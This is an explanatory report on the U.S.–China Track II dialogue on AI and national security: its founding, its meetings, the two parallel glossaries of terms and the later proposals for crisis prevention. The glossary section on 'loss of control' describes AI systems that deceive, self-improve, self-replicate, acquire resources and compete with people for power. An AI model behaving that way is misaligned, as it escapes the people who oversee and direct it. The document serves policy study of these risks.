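# The Brookings–Tsinghua Track II dialogue on AI and national security

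## How the dialogue began and how it works, 2019 to 2023

The U.S.–China dialogue on AI and national security is a series of closed meetings in which American and Chinese experts discuss the military and security uses of artificial intelligence. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, organises the American team. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, organises the Chinese team. The teams first met in October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds (numbered meetings, in person or online), according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

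The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is what diplomats call Track II, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials that bind no government. Track I talks are official talks between governments. R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at MIT who sits on the American team, argued in the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the Track II format lets participants try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials can later pick up some of the results or walk away. Edelman, a former official, added that people in government rarely have time for a hundred hours of dialogue on one subject.

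Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two think tanks invite official observers and send summary reports to government departments. Both work with CISS, and Xiao Qian, its deputy director, has taken part in the dialogue from the start.

The dialogue had no official counterpart for its first four years. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to set up government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Xiao and colleagues note that President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to launch such talks again. Nearly all public information about the unofficial dialogue comes from its hosts, funders and participants.

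### The founding, as each side tells it

The fullest account of the dialogue's founding is the transcript of a Brookings Institution webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), though the transcript is automated and rather error-prone. In the webinar, Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, explained what had worried the American side around 2018.

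The worry was an arms race, in which one state invests heavily in a new military technology, its rival does the same, and each build-up drives the other. In the worst case, both end up with reasons to fight a war that neither wanted. AI looked like a technology that could start one because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go much sooner than many people had expected. People in Washington and Beijing often talked about an AI arms race. The two countries had little trust in each other and hardly any contact on the subject, so each could easily misread what the other was building and why. Meserole wanted a channel through which each side could explain its intentions.

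Meserole also drew on nuclear history to explain why the effort should start with two countries instead of the whole world. In this reading, the useful norms against nuclear proliferation developed first between the superpowers and then spread to other countries. Norms for military AI might spread the same way.

In July 2019, Tsinghua hosted the eighth World Peace Forum, an annual security conference, in Beijing, with a special session on AI and its governance. Xiao recalled at the Brookings Institution webinar that, after the session, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two countries could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place three months later. Like Meserole, the Chinese side hoped the dialogue would provide a line of communication and reduce misunderstandings. According to Xiao and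 Zhu, CISS had been researching AI and national security since 2018.

Two private organizations funded the work: the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that publishes the magazine *Noema*. Forrest told the webinar audience that the idea went back to a conversation with a senior leader in the late 2010s about an arms race more dangerous than the nuclear one. His slogan for the project, "no harm to citizens", sets a much more ambitious goal than opening a channel of communication. The Berggruen Institute's reasoning was more measured. Its co-founder Nathan Gardels argued in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* that conflict with China was inescapable but cooperation on some dangers was still necessary. He called the practical answer "a partnership of rivals".

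### Working in private

The participants agreed at the outset to publish nothing for a while, which Meserole said took pressure off the conversation and helped trust to grow. The two chairs described the talks publicly in December 2020, fourteen months after the first round, though Meserole remembered the silence as lasting a few years.

Before the early rounds, the teams also exchanged memos. Meserole thought the most useful were those describing how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts do not understand how unreliable these systems can be, and so will field them without proper safeguards, the Americans have a reason to do the same to avoid falling behind. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans. Once both teams had described these failures in writing, neither could tell people at home that the other side was unaware of them.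 Meserole believes this helped to counter those who wanted to rush military AI into service.

The logic is sound but limited, because the memos could establish only what the experts knew, not whether the people who buy and field weapons in either country share that knowledge or act on it.

Dinners and side conversations also helped the dialogue. Meserole admitted that this sounds very basic, but counted it among the most powerful things the organisers did. The teams were lucky to have met in person in Beijing in October 2019 and in Munich in February 2020, just before the pandemic forced the next four rounds online, because they already knew each other when the online meetings began.

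The teams also discussed invented scenarios because, Xiao and Zhu explain, there were few real cases of AI in combat. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the scenarios. She said at the webinar that the teams began with short hypothetical cases, meant to get people off their prepared scripts. Even the first batch included one on AI and the use of nuclear weapons, and Schneider was surprised that the group was ready to discuss it.

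Schneider wrote cases in which an AI-enabled weapon did something its owner never intended, without revealing which country owned it. Neither team therefore had a position to defend, and both could think about how to stop the incident from growing. CISS reported that the teams worked through five such escalation vignettes at the fifth round, in October 2021. After in-person meetings resumed, they played full games in mixed teams of Americans and Chinese.

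The two teams took turns writing the scenarios, and their different choices of subject showed what each team feared. According to Xiao and Zhu, the cases came to include lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large language models that advise commanders in battle. CISS (2023) listed swarms of different kinds of drones among the topics of the eighth round, held in Milan in September 2023.

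Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, concluded from playing that AI gives commanders better information faster but also adds uncertainties that can escalate a crisis. Lu said almost everyone in the room kept returning to the need for human control. Schneider conceded that this was an optimistic picture of what games can do, and said they had also exposed points where the two sides disagreed or misread each other. A scenario that hides the culprit's identity is useful for discussing accidents, but less useful for discussing a real crisis, in which each government knows whose aircraft went down and has to decide whether to believe the other's explanation.

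### What the two chairs disclosed in December 2020

The confidential phase ended with *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), a pair of essays in *Noema*, one by Fu and one by Allen. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, was then president of Brookings and led the American side.

Allen's essay gives the four subjects of the first three rounds:

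- **Off-limits targets.** Do AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack, and should some areas be free of them altogether?
- **Proportionality and human oversight.** How can countries avoid escalation that nobody intended, by keeping force in proportion and people in charge?
- **Off-limits data.** Should there be limits on the data used to train these weapons, and agreements against corrupting another country's data so that its systems mistake civilian targets for military ones, or the reverse?
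- **International norms.** What part should the two countries play in building norms and reducing risk?

Both teams wanted more testing and more research into AI whose workings people can explain, because machine-learning systems often fail in ways people do not expect or understand. They also worried that the speed of AI could quickly escalate a conflict, and that AI weapons could spread to non-state groups or kill civilians by mistake.

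Allen then listed three points that both teams affirmed. The first was that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction (telling military targets from civilian ones) and proportionality (keeping civilian harm in proportion to the military gain), which would require training developers and operators and holding them responsible. The second was that these weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and the third was that the dialogue should continue.

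These are modest commitments. The first mostly applies existing law to a new kind of weapon, though it goes further by including developers. The second has the most substance, but it does not specify how much control is "appropriate". After the October 2020 round, CISS (2020) had reported a firmer agreement that there should always be human supervision throughout an AI system's autonomous decision-making. The third point is an agreement to meet again. None of the three points mentions nuclear weapons. Allen said that they reflected the experts' views and not necessarily those of either government.

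Allen also wrote that experts on national security technology in the two countries agreed about the risks more than they disagreed. That may be right, but Allen knew best the experts who had taken part in the talks, and people who accept such an invitation are probably easier to agree with than those who refuse it.

Fu argued in the essay that a worldwide ban on weapons that find and kill people by themselves would be hard to reach and that the militarisation of AI was "all but inevitable", so it made more sense to hold the weapons to existing law. Fu saw three dangers. The first was that technical defects could make it hard for an attacker to confine a strike to its target. The second was that biased or contaminated training data could mislead commanders. For example, if another country poisons the data, a system may deliver false reconnaissance that leads officers to move forces. The third,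 which Fu called the ultimate challenge, was the difficulty of getting people and machines to work together, because machines lack intuition, common sense and a sense of responsibility, and people cannot easily follow how machines reach their results.

On this basis, Fu set out some of the Chinese experts' demands: a threshold for human involvement, respect for the judgement of human commanders, and rules for collecting and labelling military data. Fu also reported a Chinese proposal to grade weapons on five levels of autonomy: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The scale resembles the one engineers use for self-driving cars and was meant to clarify what role people keep at each level. The essay names the levels but does not define the boundaries between them, which is the hard part, and the proposal was not among the points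 both teams affirmed. More than three years later, Xiao and Zhu still described classifying autonomy as a direction to explore.

The day after the essays appeared, members of both teams presented the project at a Tsinghua forum. According to CISS (2020), Chinese experts there proposed a "traffic light" rule that would bar AI-enabled weapons from attacking civilian targets and let them attack only fully identified military ones. Fu called for an international committee on AI governance like the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival blocs discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The South China Morning Post quoted Fu telling the forum that the committee should be "very inclusive".

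Both chairs wanted governments to take over. Fu asked for official discussions between the two countries. Allen argued for acting before armed forces had built AI into their plans, since few would give up an expensive capability afterwards. Allen pointed out that serious talks on cyberspace had begun only once the infrastructure was in place and under attack.

### Fourteen rounds

Official talks did not begin for another three and a half years, and the unofficial talks continued. CISS posts a notice after most rounds, and most of the dates below come from those notices.

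| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | Limits on AI-enabled weapons |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich | Limits on AI-enabled weapons |
| 3 | 26–27 October 2020 | Online | Targets, human supervision, data, norms |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | – |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | Key terms; five escalation vignettes |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | Lethal autonomous weapons; testing standards |
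| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | – | Start of a working group on terms |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | Terms; drone swarms; language models |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | Terms; official AI talks; crisis simulation |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Risks of advanced AI; disinformation |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
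| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Risk tiers; loss of control; AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control; misuse by non-state groups |

CISS's later notices date the third round to 31 October 2020, but this cannot be right, because CISS had published its report on the meeting the day before. CISS (2023) gives no date for the seventh round. According to a notice on the terminology group's first meeting, in August 2023, the group had been founded at the seventh round, so the round came before that meeting.

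Xiao and Zhu say that the teams kept up two dialogues a year even when relations were at their worst, but the calendar lists only three rounds for 2022 and 2023 combined. Xiao conceded at the webinar that new sanctions made the talks harder. The first in-person meeting was in Beijing, an exception to the claim that these meetings take place in third countries.

The dialogue's focus has shifted over the years. At the sixth round, the experts were still asking what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. CISS (2022) reported that they concluded they would need some agreement on rules for using such weapons before they could discuss confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as advance notice, that lower the risk of one side misreading the other. In Venice, a whole session dealt with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to CISS (2024). "Loss of control", the danger that people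 can no longer direct or stop an AI system, was on the agenda in Dubai and again in Munich three months later, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) and CISS (2026).

The unofficial US-China talks held in Thailand in May 2024 were not part of the Brookings–CISS series, though they resembled it. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports that they also used invented scenarios with anonymous countries, but it mentions neither Brookings nor CISS, and the tenth Brookings–CISS round took place in Bali a month later. The Thailand meeting was very probably part of a separate Track II project on testing military AI. The Americans there, among them Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted to finish a set of standards for such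 testing. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presents a white paper on the same subject, which American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed in December 2024 after nearly two years of Track II talks.

### Who takes part

Recent rounds have brought together 30 to 40 people or more. Colin Kahl, who had been under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, took over from Allen as head of the American delegation and was speaking at the rounds by September 2023. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and has worked on China policy in government, runs the project day to day. Besides Meserole, Schneider and Edelman, the American participants have included Melanie Sisson, a Brookings fellow who chaired the session on advanced AI in Venice, and Michael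 Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic, who moderated the military scenarios in Milan. Not all the American participants are strictly outside government, since Jackie Kerr, who helped lead the session on terms in Bali according to CISS (2024), is from the National Defense University, which belongs to the U.S. Department of Defense.

The Chinese team draws on a pool of two or three dozen experts, according to Xiao, and they hold their own meetings between rounds. Li Bin, an international relations professor at Tsinghua, led the team in 2020. By October 2021, Zhu Qichao of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology was leading it. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), an interim report from CISS, lists 17 members, not including Zhu, and mentions a few other important ones "who prefer not to be identified".

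Zhu does appear in another document from 2024, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms*, the Chinese half of the project's paired glossaries. It lists the 14 people in the group that wrote it. Two, Zhu and Xie Haibin, are professors at the National University of Defense Technology, and two others, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, are retired senior colonels who used to work at China's National Defense University. Most of the rest are academics and CISS staff. Brookings's page for the American glossary does not name its experts.

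## The two glossaries of AI terms, 2024 to 2026

The two teams turned to definitions because each was often unsure what the other meant. Colin Kahl told the Brookings Institution webinar that the lack of agreed definitions had limited how precisely they could understand each other's views. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the dialogue through its terminology group in September 2023, said that by then everyone agreed somebody should manage the risks of AI, but people kept getting stuck on what those risks were. Some were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI made worse, and Dong wanted to know which ones were new.

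At the webinar, Xiao Qian cited the precedent of the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) published in 2022. Xiao said the glossary had taken ten years of difficult discussions, and asked why China and the United States could not do the same for AI if five governments could agree on words for something so sensitive.

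The Brookings and CISS expert teams produced two texts, whereas the governments of the nuclear powers jointly produced one.

### Two texts under the same headings

At its first meeting, in August 2023, the terminology group discussed a list of entries and agreed that each side would write its own explanations, according to Tsinghua CISS. By early 2024 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and CISS reported that 25 had reached "joint interpretation". (CISS dates these figures to February 2023, before the group first met, but probably meant February 2024.) The teams never published an agreed text, so "joint interpretation" may only have meant that both sides had explained the same term.

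At the Munich round in February 2024, the teams began with six terms: lethality, autonomy and automation, unmanned systems, weapons systems, autonomous weapons, and human-machine interaction. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), they chose to compare what their governments' agencies had already published rather than look for a definition both could accept. Compromise wording would probably have been vague, and would have hidden the disagreements the teams wanted to see.

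Brookings (2024) published the American glossary on 30 August 2024, and CISS published a Chinese one the same year. Each has 26 headings in the same five groups, from weapons to the relationship between people and machines, but the definitions are separate. Brookings calls the glossaries "parallel", while others have used looser terms. Andrew Forrest praised a "common glossary" at the webinar. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a China Daily report on the event, called it "shared" and attributed the description to Kahl. In the transcript, Kahl says only that the teams worked together on "a glossary".

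The second instalment dealt with risk. In Munich in February 2025 the teams proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American definitions appeared on 15 March and the Chinese report a week later. On 20 January 2026 both sides added the term "loss of control".

The experts took most of the 2024 definitions from existing sources. The Americans relied largely on Pentagon documents and took some definitions from other government bodies and think tanks. The Chinese experts used military reference works, national technical standards, a government paper for the United Nations and academic writing. Jacquelyn Schneider pointed out at the webinar that the United States had published and debated its policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable public statements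 from China. The glossaries therefore often pair a definition from a Pentagon rule with one from a Chinese textbook.

### Autonomous weapons

The difference matters most for autonomous weapons, the dialogue's first subject. Under the American definition, which comes from a 2023 Pentagon directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

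The Chinese entry contains no such test. It consists of passages from a working paper that China submitted to UN talks on these weapons in 2022, which argues for dividing them into two classes, banning the "unacceptable" ones and regulating the "acceptable" ones. As CISS quotes the paper elsewhere in the glossary, an unacceptable weapon has at least these five features:

- lethality, meaning that it carries enough force to kill
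- full autonomy, with no human intervention or control during the whole mission
- irreversibility, meaning that nobody can stop it once it is active
- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions beyond what people can predict

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must stay under human control, allow people to intervene at any time and comply with the laws of war.

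Suppose a drone circles over an area, finds a radar station on its own and dives into it unless an operator calls it back. Under the American definition this is an autonomous weapon, because it picks its own target. Under the Chinese scheme it cannot be "unacceptable", because the operator can recall it, so it lacks irreversibility. If the operator really can intervene throughout and the attack is lawful, it is "acceptable".

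If the drone has no recall link but can still attack only radar stations, its classification under the American definition stays the same. Under the Chinese scheme, it is neither unacceptable nor acceptable. It is not unacceptable because, although it is now irreversible, it does not kill regardless of target or learn as it flies. It is not acceptable because nobody can intervene. Weapons of roughly this kind have existed for decades.

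All this assumes that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. The English wording, "should meet, but not be limited to", is clumsy, but requiring only one feature would make little sense, because an ordinary rifle would then be unacceptable just for being lethal.

Read this way, the unacceptable class is very small. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and it is hard to imagine a commander wanting a weapon that nobody can stop or predict. A ban on such weapons would barely constrain China or anyone else. If negotiators agreed to "prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons" without settling the definition, an American might expect limits on a broad class of real systems, while a Chinese counterpart could believe the ban covered almost nothing in either arsenal. The American definition does not restrict anything either, because it describes a class of weapons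 but leaves open which of them an army may use.

The glossaries differ less on which functions matter. The Chinese paper divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and argues that autonomy in functions other than killing, as in a reconnaissance drone, raises no humanitarian concern. The American definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes such a drone, because it does not engage targets. Neither glossary adopts the five-level scale of autonomy that Fu Ying described in 2020.

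### Human control

"Meaningful human control" is a common phrase in debates about these weapons. The Chinese experts write that it is "not an official military term" but a concept from scholarly papers, and give their own understanding of it. Brookings takes its definition from a 2015 CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The Pentagon directive uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the American glossary lists separately.

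The American definition has three parts. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure the action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure they can control it effectively.

The Chinese definition is mostly about timing. It requires people to confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, so that the decision never depends only on sensors or the machine's judgement.

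An operator who gets a prompt before each strike, has two seconds to answer and always presses "confirm" would seem to satisfy the Chinese definition. The same operator would fail the American one, because they have neither the time nor the information to make an informed decision. In a different case, a well-trained officer studies an area, establishes that the only targets there are enemy warships and launches a thoroughly tested weapon that then chooses among them. This arguably meets the American definition, but it fails the Chinese one because nobody confirms the target before the strike.

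So the Chinese experts ask for more human involvement at the moment of attack than the American text does. They also ask for more than a weapon needs to avoid being classed as unacceptable under their own government's paper. This is a good reason to keep the experts' views separate from the government's. The sentence on confirming strikes is the experts' understanding of an unofficial phrase, while the five features are a position China has put forward at the United Nations.

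### Smaller differences

Several other entries look alike until someone tries to use them.

| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How much information people can get about an AI system, from its design and training data to its use | People can clearly understand how a system decides, operates and uses data, but transparency must not harm national interests or those of stakeholders |
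| Controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | People can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate a system, and they bear final responsibility |
| Unmanned system | A machine that performs missions with no operator aboard; missiles, rockets and artillery do not count | Nearly the same wording, without the exclusion |
| Swarm or cluster | Robots or uncrewed vehicles that coordinate to carry out a task | A group of AI computing units, such as servers, under unified control; separately, "swarm intelligence" in groups of simple individuals |

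The condition on transparency would matter if the two governments ever promised to be transparent about military AI. China could withhold almost anything on grounds of national interest and still meet the Chinese experts' definition. The American definition has no such exception and needs none, because it only describes how much information is available and doesn't require anyone to provide more. The Pentagon also keeps secrets, and the Chinese definition at least states a limit that both armed forces would surely insist on.

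The two glossaries differ on "controllability" partly because they arrange the terms differently. The Chinese experts include the ability to switch off a misbehaving system in controllability, while the Americans put it under a separate term, "governability". The Chinese entry also states that people are ultimately responsible, which neither American entry does.

Because the American definition excludes missiles, a treaty on "unmanned systems" might or might not cover cruise missiles, depending on whose glossary the drafters used. The Americans took the exclusion from a civilian standards agency, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the Pentagon's dictionary defines a guided missile as an unmanned vehicle.

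The entries on swarms barely overlap. Participants in the dialogue had discussed drone swarms in Milan in 2023, but the first Chinese definition under this heading comes from a national computing standard and could apply to a data centre.

### How much harm is catastrophic or existential

The nine terms of March 2025 include two for very large disasters. In the American glossary, a catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that permanently harms 20% of a country's people, or that makes half of its infrastructure or half of its livable environment unusable, even temporarily. An existential risk has the same thresholds, applied to the whole world.

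The United States has about 340 million people, China about 1.4 billion and the world about 8.3 billion. The population thresholds are therefore:

| Event | People permanently harmed |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic for the United States | 68 million |
| Catastrophic for China | 280 million |
| Existential | About 1.7 billion |

These thresholds produce strange results. A disaster that killed 200 million people in China would not be catastrophic by the population test, though it would probably meet one of the others. A pandemic that killed a billion people worldwide would not be existential. But a cyberattack that shut down half of a country's infrastructure for a weekend would be catastrophic even if nobody died, and one that did the same to half of the world's infrastructure would be existential.

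Writers on AI risk normally use "existential" for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The American threshold is much lower, since an event that barely met it could leave more than six billion people unharmed. Readers who know the word from that literature are likely to misread the glossary.

Both thresholds appear to come from American defence planning in the 1960s. Their footnotes cite *How Much Is Enough?*, a book on that planning by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith. Planners used similar figures, between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, to judge how much destruction the United States had to be able to threaten in order to deter a nuclear attack. The figures were an estimate of the losses a government would find unbearable, so applying them to the whole world does not make them a measure of what humanity could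 survive.

The other American entries are closer to the dialogue's military subject. Escalation is an increase in military activity that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant, or that provokes a response that crosses one. It is unintentional if the state that caused it did not mean to cross the threshold or did not foresee doing so. Strategic stability is an "impermanent condition" in which neither side has a rational reason to use force first. This definition is much broader than the term's usual subject, nuclear weapons. The nine American entries also include the "out of control AI-powered military crisis", the idea behind Melanie Sisson's later proposals.

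### Loss of control

The American entry on loss of control is one sentence long. It describes a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, and it lists possible causes including misalignment (the system pursues aims its makers did not intend), deception, self-improvement and self-replication.

The Chinese entry is a short bilingual report by Li Qiang, a scholar of military law at China University of Political Science and Law. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li acknowledges that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control, so Li starts from the ordinary meaning of control and defines its absence. Under this definition, control is lost if a system fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

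The second half of Li's definition is close to the American one, but the first half is much broader. Suppose a targeting program mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, and the operator notices and switches it off. This is a loss of control in Li's sense, because the program did not do what people intended, but not in the American sense, because the operator was in charge throughout. If the two countries ever set up a hotline for reporting losses of control, the Chinese side could be obliged to report many ordinary malfunctions that the American side would not report.

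Li also includes a danger that most American experts would call misuse. AI models learn some of the science behind nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from their training data, and extremists could use them to help build such weapons. In that case, people would have lost control over dangerous knowledge, even though the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks.

This part and Li's most dramatic scenario both come from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. In that scenario, an AI system suddenly becomes much more intelligent, acquires resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and competes with people for power. The scenario overlaps with the American list, most clearly on self-replication, so both sides fear a runaway system. The newsletter AI Safety in China covered version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026.

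In the report, Li suggests applying to AI systems two tests from international law that lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act.

Under the first test, a state that deploys an autonomous drone and plans its missions controls it, whatever the drone then attacks. Under the second, the state could argue that it never ordered the strike because the drone chose the target. Li does not choose between the tests. The second looks like a poor fit for drones, since armed groups have commanders who can disobey a foreign sponsor, while a drone is the state's own equipment, and a government should not be able to disown a strike because its weapon was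 too autonomous.

### Are the differences themselves the finding?

Dong Ting believes the disagreements are the most useful product of this work. At the webinar, Dong said that comparing definitions had helped the teams see where their perceptions of risk diverge, and that the aim was to understand "why we define things differently". On meaningful human control, for instance, they were looking for a consensus and tracing how each country's technological traditions and security culture had shaped its understanding of the term. Dong added that the work on terms had created "conceptual meeting points" at a time when substantive dialogue was becoming harder.

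The first part of this holds up well. The two entries on autonomous weapons show that the term "autonomous weapons" can cover a large class of existing weapons or, with "unacceptable" in front of it, almost none. This is useful to know before a negotiation starts, and a single compromise text would have hidden it.

The explanation from culture is weaker. Some of the differences probably owe more to which handbook the authors used. The entry on clusters, for example, does not show that Chinese officers think of a drone swarm as a group of servers. Other differences are diplomatic. The Chinese entry on autonomous weapons includes a warning that broad bans could undermine countries' legitimate defence, which supports a negotiating position but reveals little about how Chinese experts understand the technology.

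Dong makes a similar point about the competition over words in a 2025 article, *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is the greatest risk of AI?"), arguing that uncertainty about the dangers turns risk assessment into "strategic gamesmanship". American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models, for example, presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. If countries choose their terms partly for advantage, a published definition is not a reliable guide to what its writers fear.

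The webinar offered another reason for caution, because a national tradition cannot explain much if the country's own experts are split. Ryan Hass had noticed that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in general. Dong attributed this to philosophy, saying that Chinese thought treats intelligence as an endless process of learning from experience, while Western thought is more at ease with the idea of absolute knowledge. Lu Chuanying was sceptical that current methods would lead to AGI, but Xiao Qian said that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about this and that some strongly believe AGI is coming.

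Schneider thought the label "AGI" mattered less than what leaders believe, because a government that thinks it has AGI may be willing to let it make strategic decisions. Schneider also cited confusion over such terms as a reason to have a glossary, but the American glossary still has no entry for AGI.

The bigger limitation is that each glossary gives one side's definitions, and neither explains why the two entries on a term differ or which differences the teams consider important. If the teams worked that out in their meetings, as Dong suggests, most of the benefit has gone to the few dozen people who were there.

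The definitions also do not commit anyone. Brookings states that none of the American ones is official or authoritative and that government policy will supersede them. Two professors from a Chinese military university helped write the Chinese glossary, but an American diplomat who quoted its entry on human control to a Chinese general could not expect him or her to accept it. The entries also leave open the hardest practical questions, such as how much an operator must know for a decision to be "informed", or how long a confirmation remains valid before a strike. Only the two governments can settle these. In May 2026, a CISS scholar quoted in AI Safety in China still listed dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks among the narrow subjects on which the governments could start.

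## Proposals for reducing the risks of military AI, 2025 and 2026

While the terminology group was still defining risks, several members of the dialogue began proposing what the two countries should do about them. Their main text, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, opens with an essay by Melanie Sisson, who studies nuclear strategy and military technology at Brookings. Colin Kahl, Xiao Qian and CISS fellow Sun Chenghao reply to it, and Sisson closes the paper. Each wrote separately, so none of the proposals is a joint position of the two teams or the two governments.

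The text dates from the second half of 2025. Xiao's part (2025) refers to the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released in July. CISS posted that part on 18 November, two days after the Dubai round ended.

### The four phases of a crisis

Sisson wants to protect civilians from "AI-powered military crises", meaning crises between states that start with the failure or use of an AI-enabled military system. Governance makes such crises less likely, and preparedness limits the harm when one happens anyway. To work out what to govern, Sisson divides a crisis into four phases:

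1. **Initiation.** The system fails, or a government uses it in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not.
2. **Action.** The system does something that another state can observe.
3. **Effect.** The action kills or injures civilians, or damages infrastructure, military forces or the environment.
4. **Response.** The harmed state limits the damage at home, fights the force it holds responsible, or retaliates.

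Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure: an error in the AI model that people can identify, an error they cannot identify because the model is opaque or malicious, and a natural event, including one in space, that distorts a signal the system relies on.

The four kinds of government use come from two distinctions. A state can disrupt another's systems (for example, by jamming them or flooding them with data) or destroy them, and it can do so deliberately or through an accident or unauthorised act.

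Suppose one country's patrol drone is flying at night near another country's destroyer. A solar storm distorts the signal from the ship's navigation radar, and the drone's AI model mistakes it for the signal of a missile-guidance radar. This error is the initiation. The drone then jams the radar, which is the action. Unable to detect nearby vessels, the destroyer hits a fishing boat, killing 20 people, which is the effect. The destroyer's captain responds by shooting down the drone. If the drone's owner then sends more AI-enabled aircraft, each could also fail or provoke someone, and the crisis may spiral.

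The captain doesn't know about the solar storm, so the failure looks just like a deliberate attack on the ship's radar. The drone's owner may not yet know about the jamming and sees only that someone has destroyed its aircraft. Sisson sorts crises by their cause, but people in a crisis see only actions and have to guess the cause. The model is therefore more useful to people planning for a crisis than to anyone on the ship.

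### Three ways to rank the dangers

Governments cannot regulate everything at once, so Sisson offers three ways to decide what to regulate first. They can multiply the probability of a crisis by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios that could lead to one, or start with the systems closest to deployment. The invented figures below show how much the choice of method matters.

| Incident | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Chance × deaths | Foreseeable scenarios | Ready for use |
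|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol drone misreads a signal at sea | 10% | 20 | 2 | 30 | Now |
| Planning software gives a fleet commander a false picture | 1% | 20,000 | 200 | 50 | In two years |
| AI cyberweapon spreads into a nuclear command network | 0.01% | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 | In five years |

The cyberweapon ranks first and the drone last by probability times seriousness. The planning software ranks first by number of scenarios, and the drone ranks first by nearness to deployment.

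Sisson admits that all three methods are weak. There is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities, and errors in small ones can change the ranking. If the chance of the cyberweapon incident is one in ten million instead of one in ten thousand, its score drops from 1,000 to 1, below the drone's. People cannot foresee every scenario, and forecasts of when a technology will be ready need constant updating.

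Other problems are that the number of scenarios depends on how finely the analyst divides them, and that armed forces often keep secret what they are about to deploy.

Governments could also rank dangers by harm to civilians alone, or combine several criteria. Sisson sees no reason to trust one method over another, but insists that this uncertainty does not justify inaction. That seems right, but without a preferred method, governments cannot use the model to settle a dispute. If Washington and Beijing fear different things, each can choose the method that ranks its own fear highest.

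### Why limits on military AI are hard to check

Kahl expects the two governments would struggle to check compliance even if they agreed on what to govern, because of a "double-distinguishability problem". AI software with military uses, such as a hacking tool, is likely to be on both civilian and military networks. It is also extremely hard to tell from the outside whether a drone or satellite runs AI software. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos but not to tell whether a drone picks its own targets, and engineers could change that with a software update.

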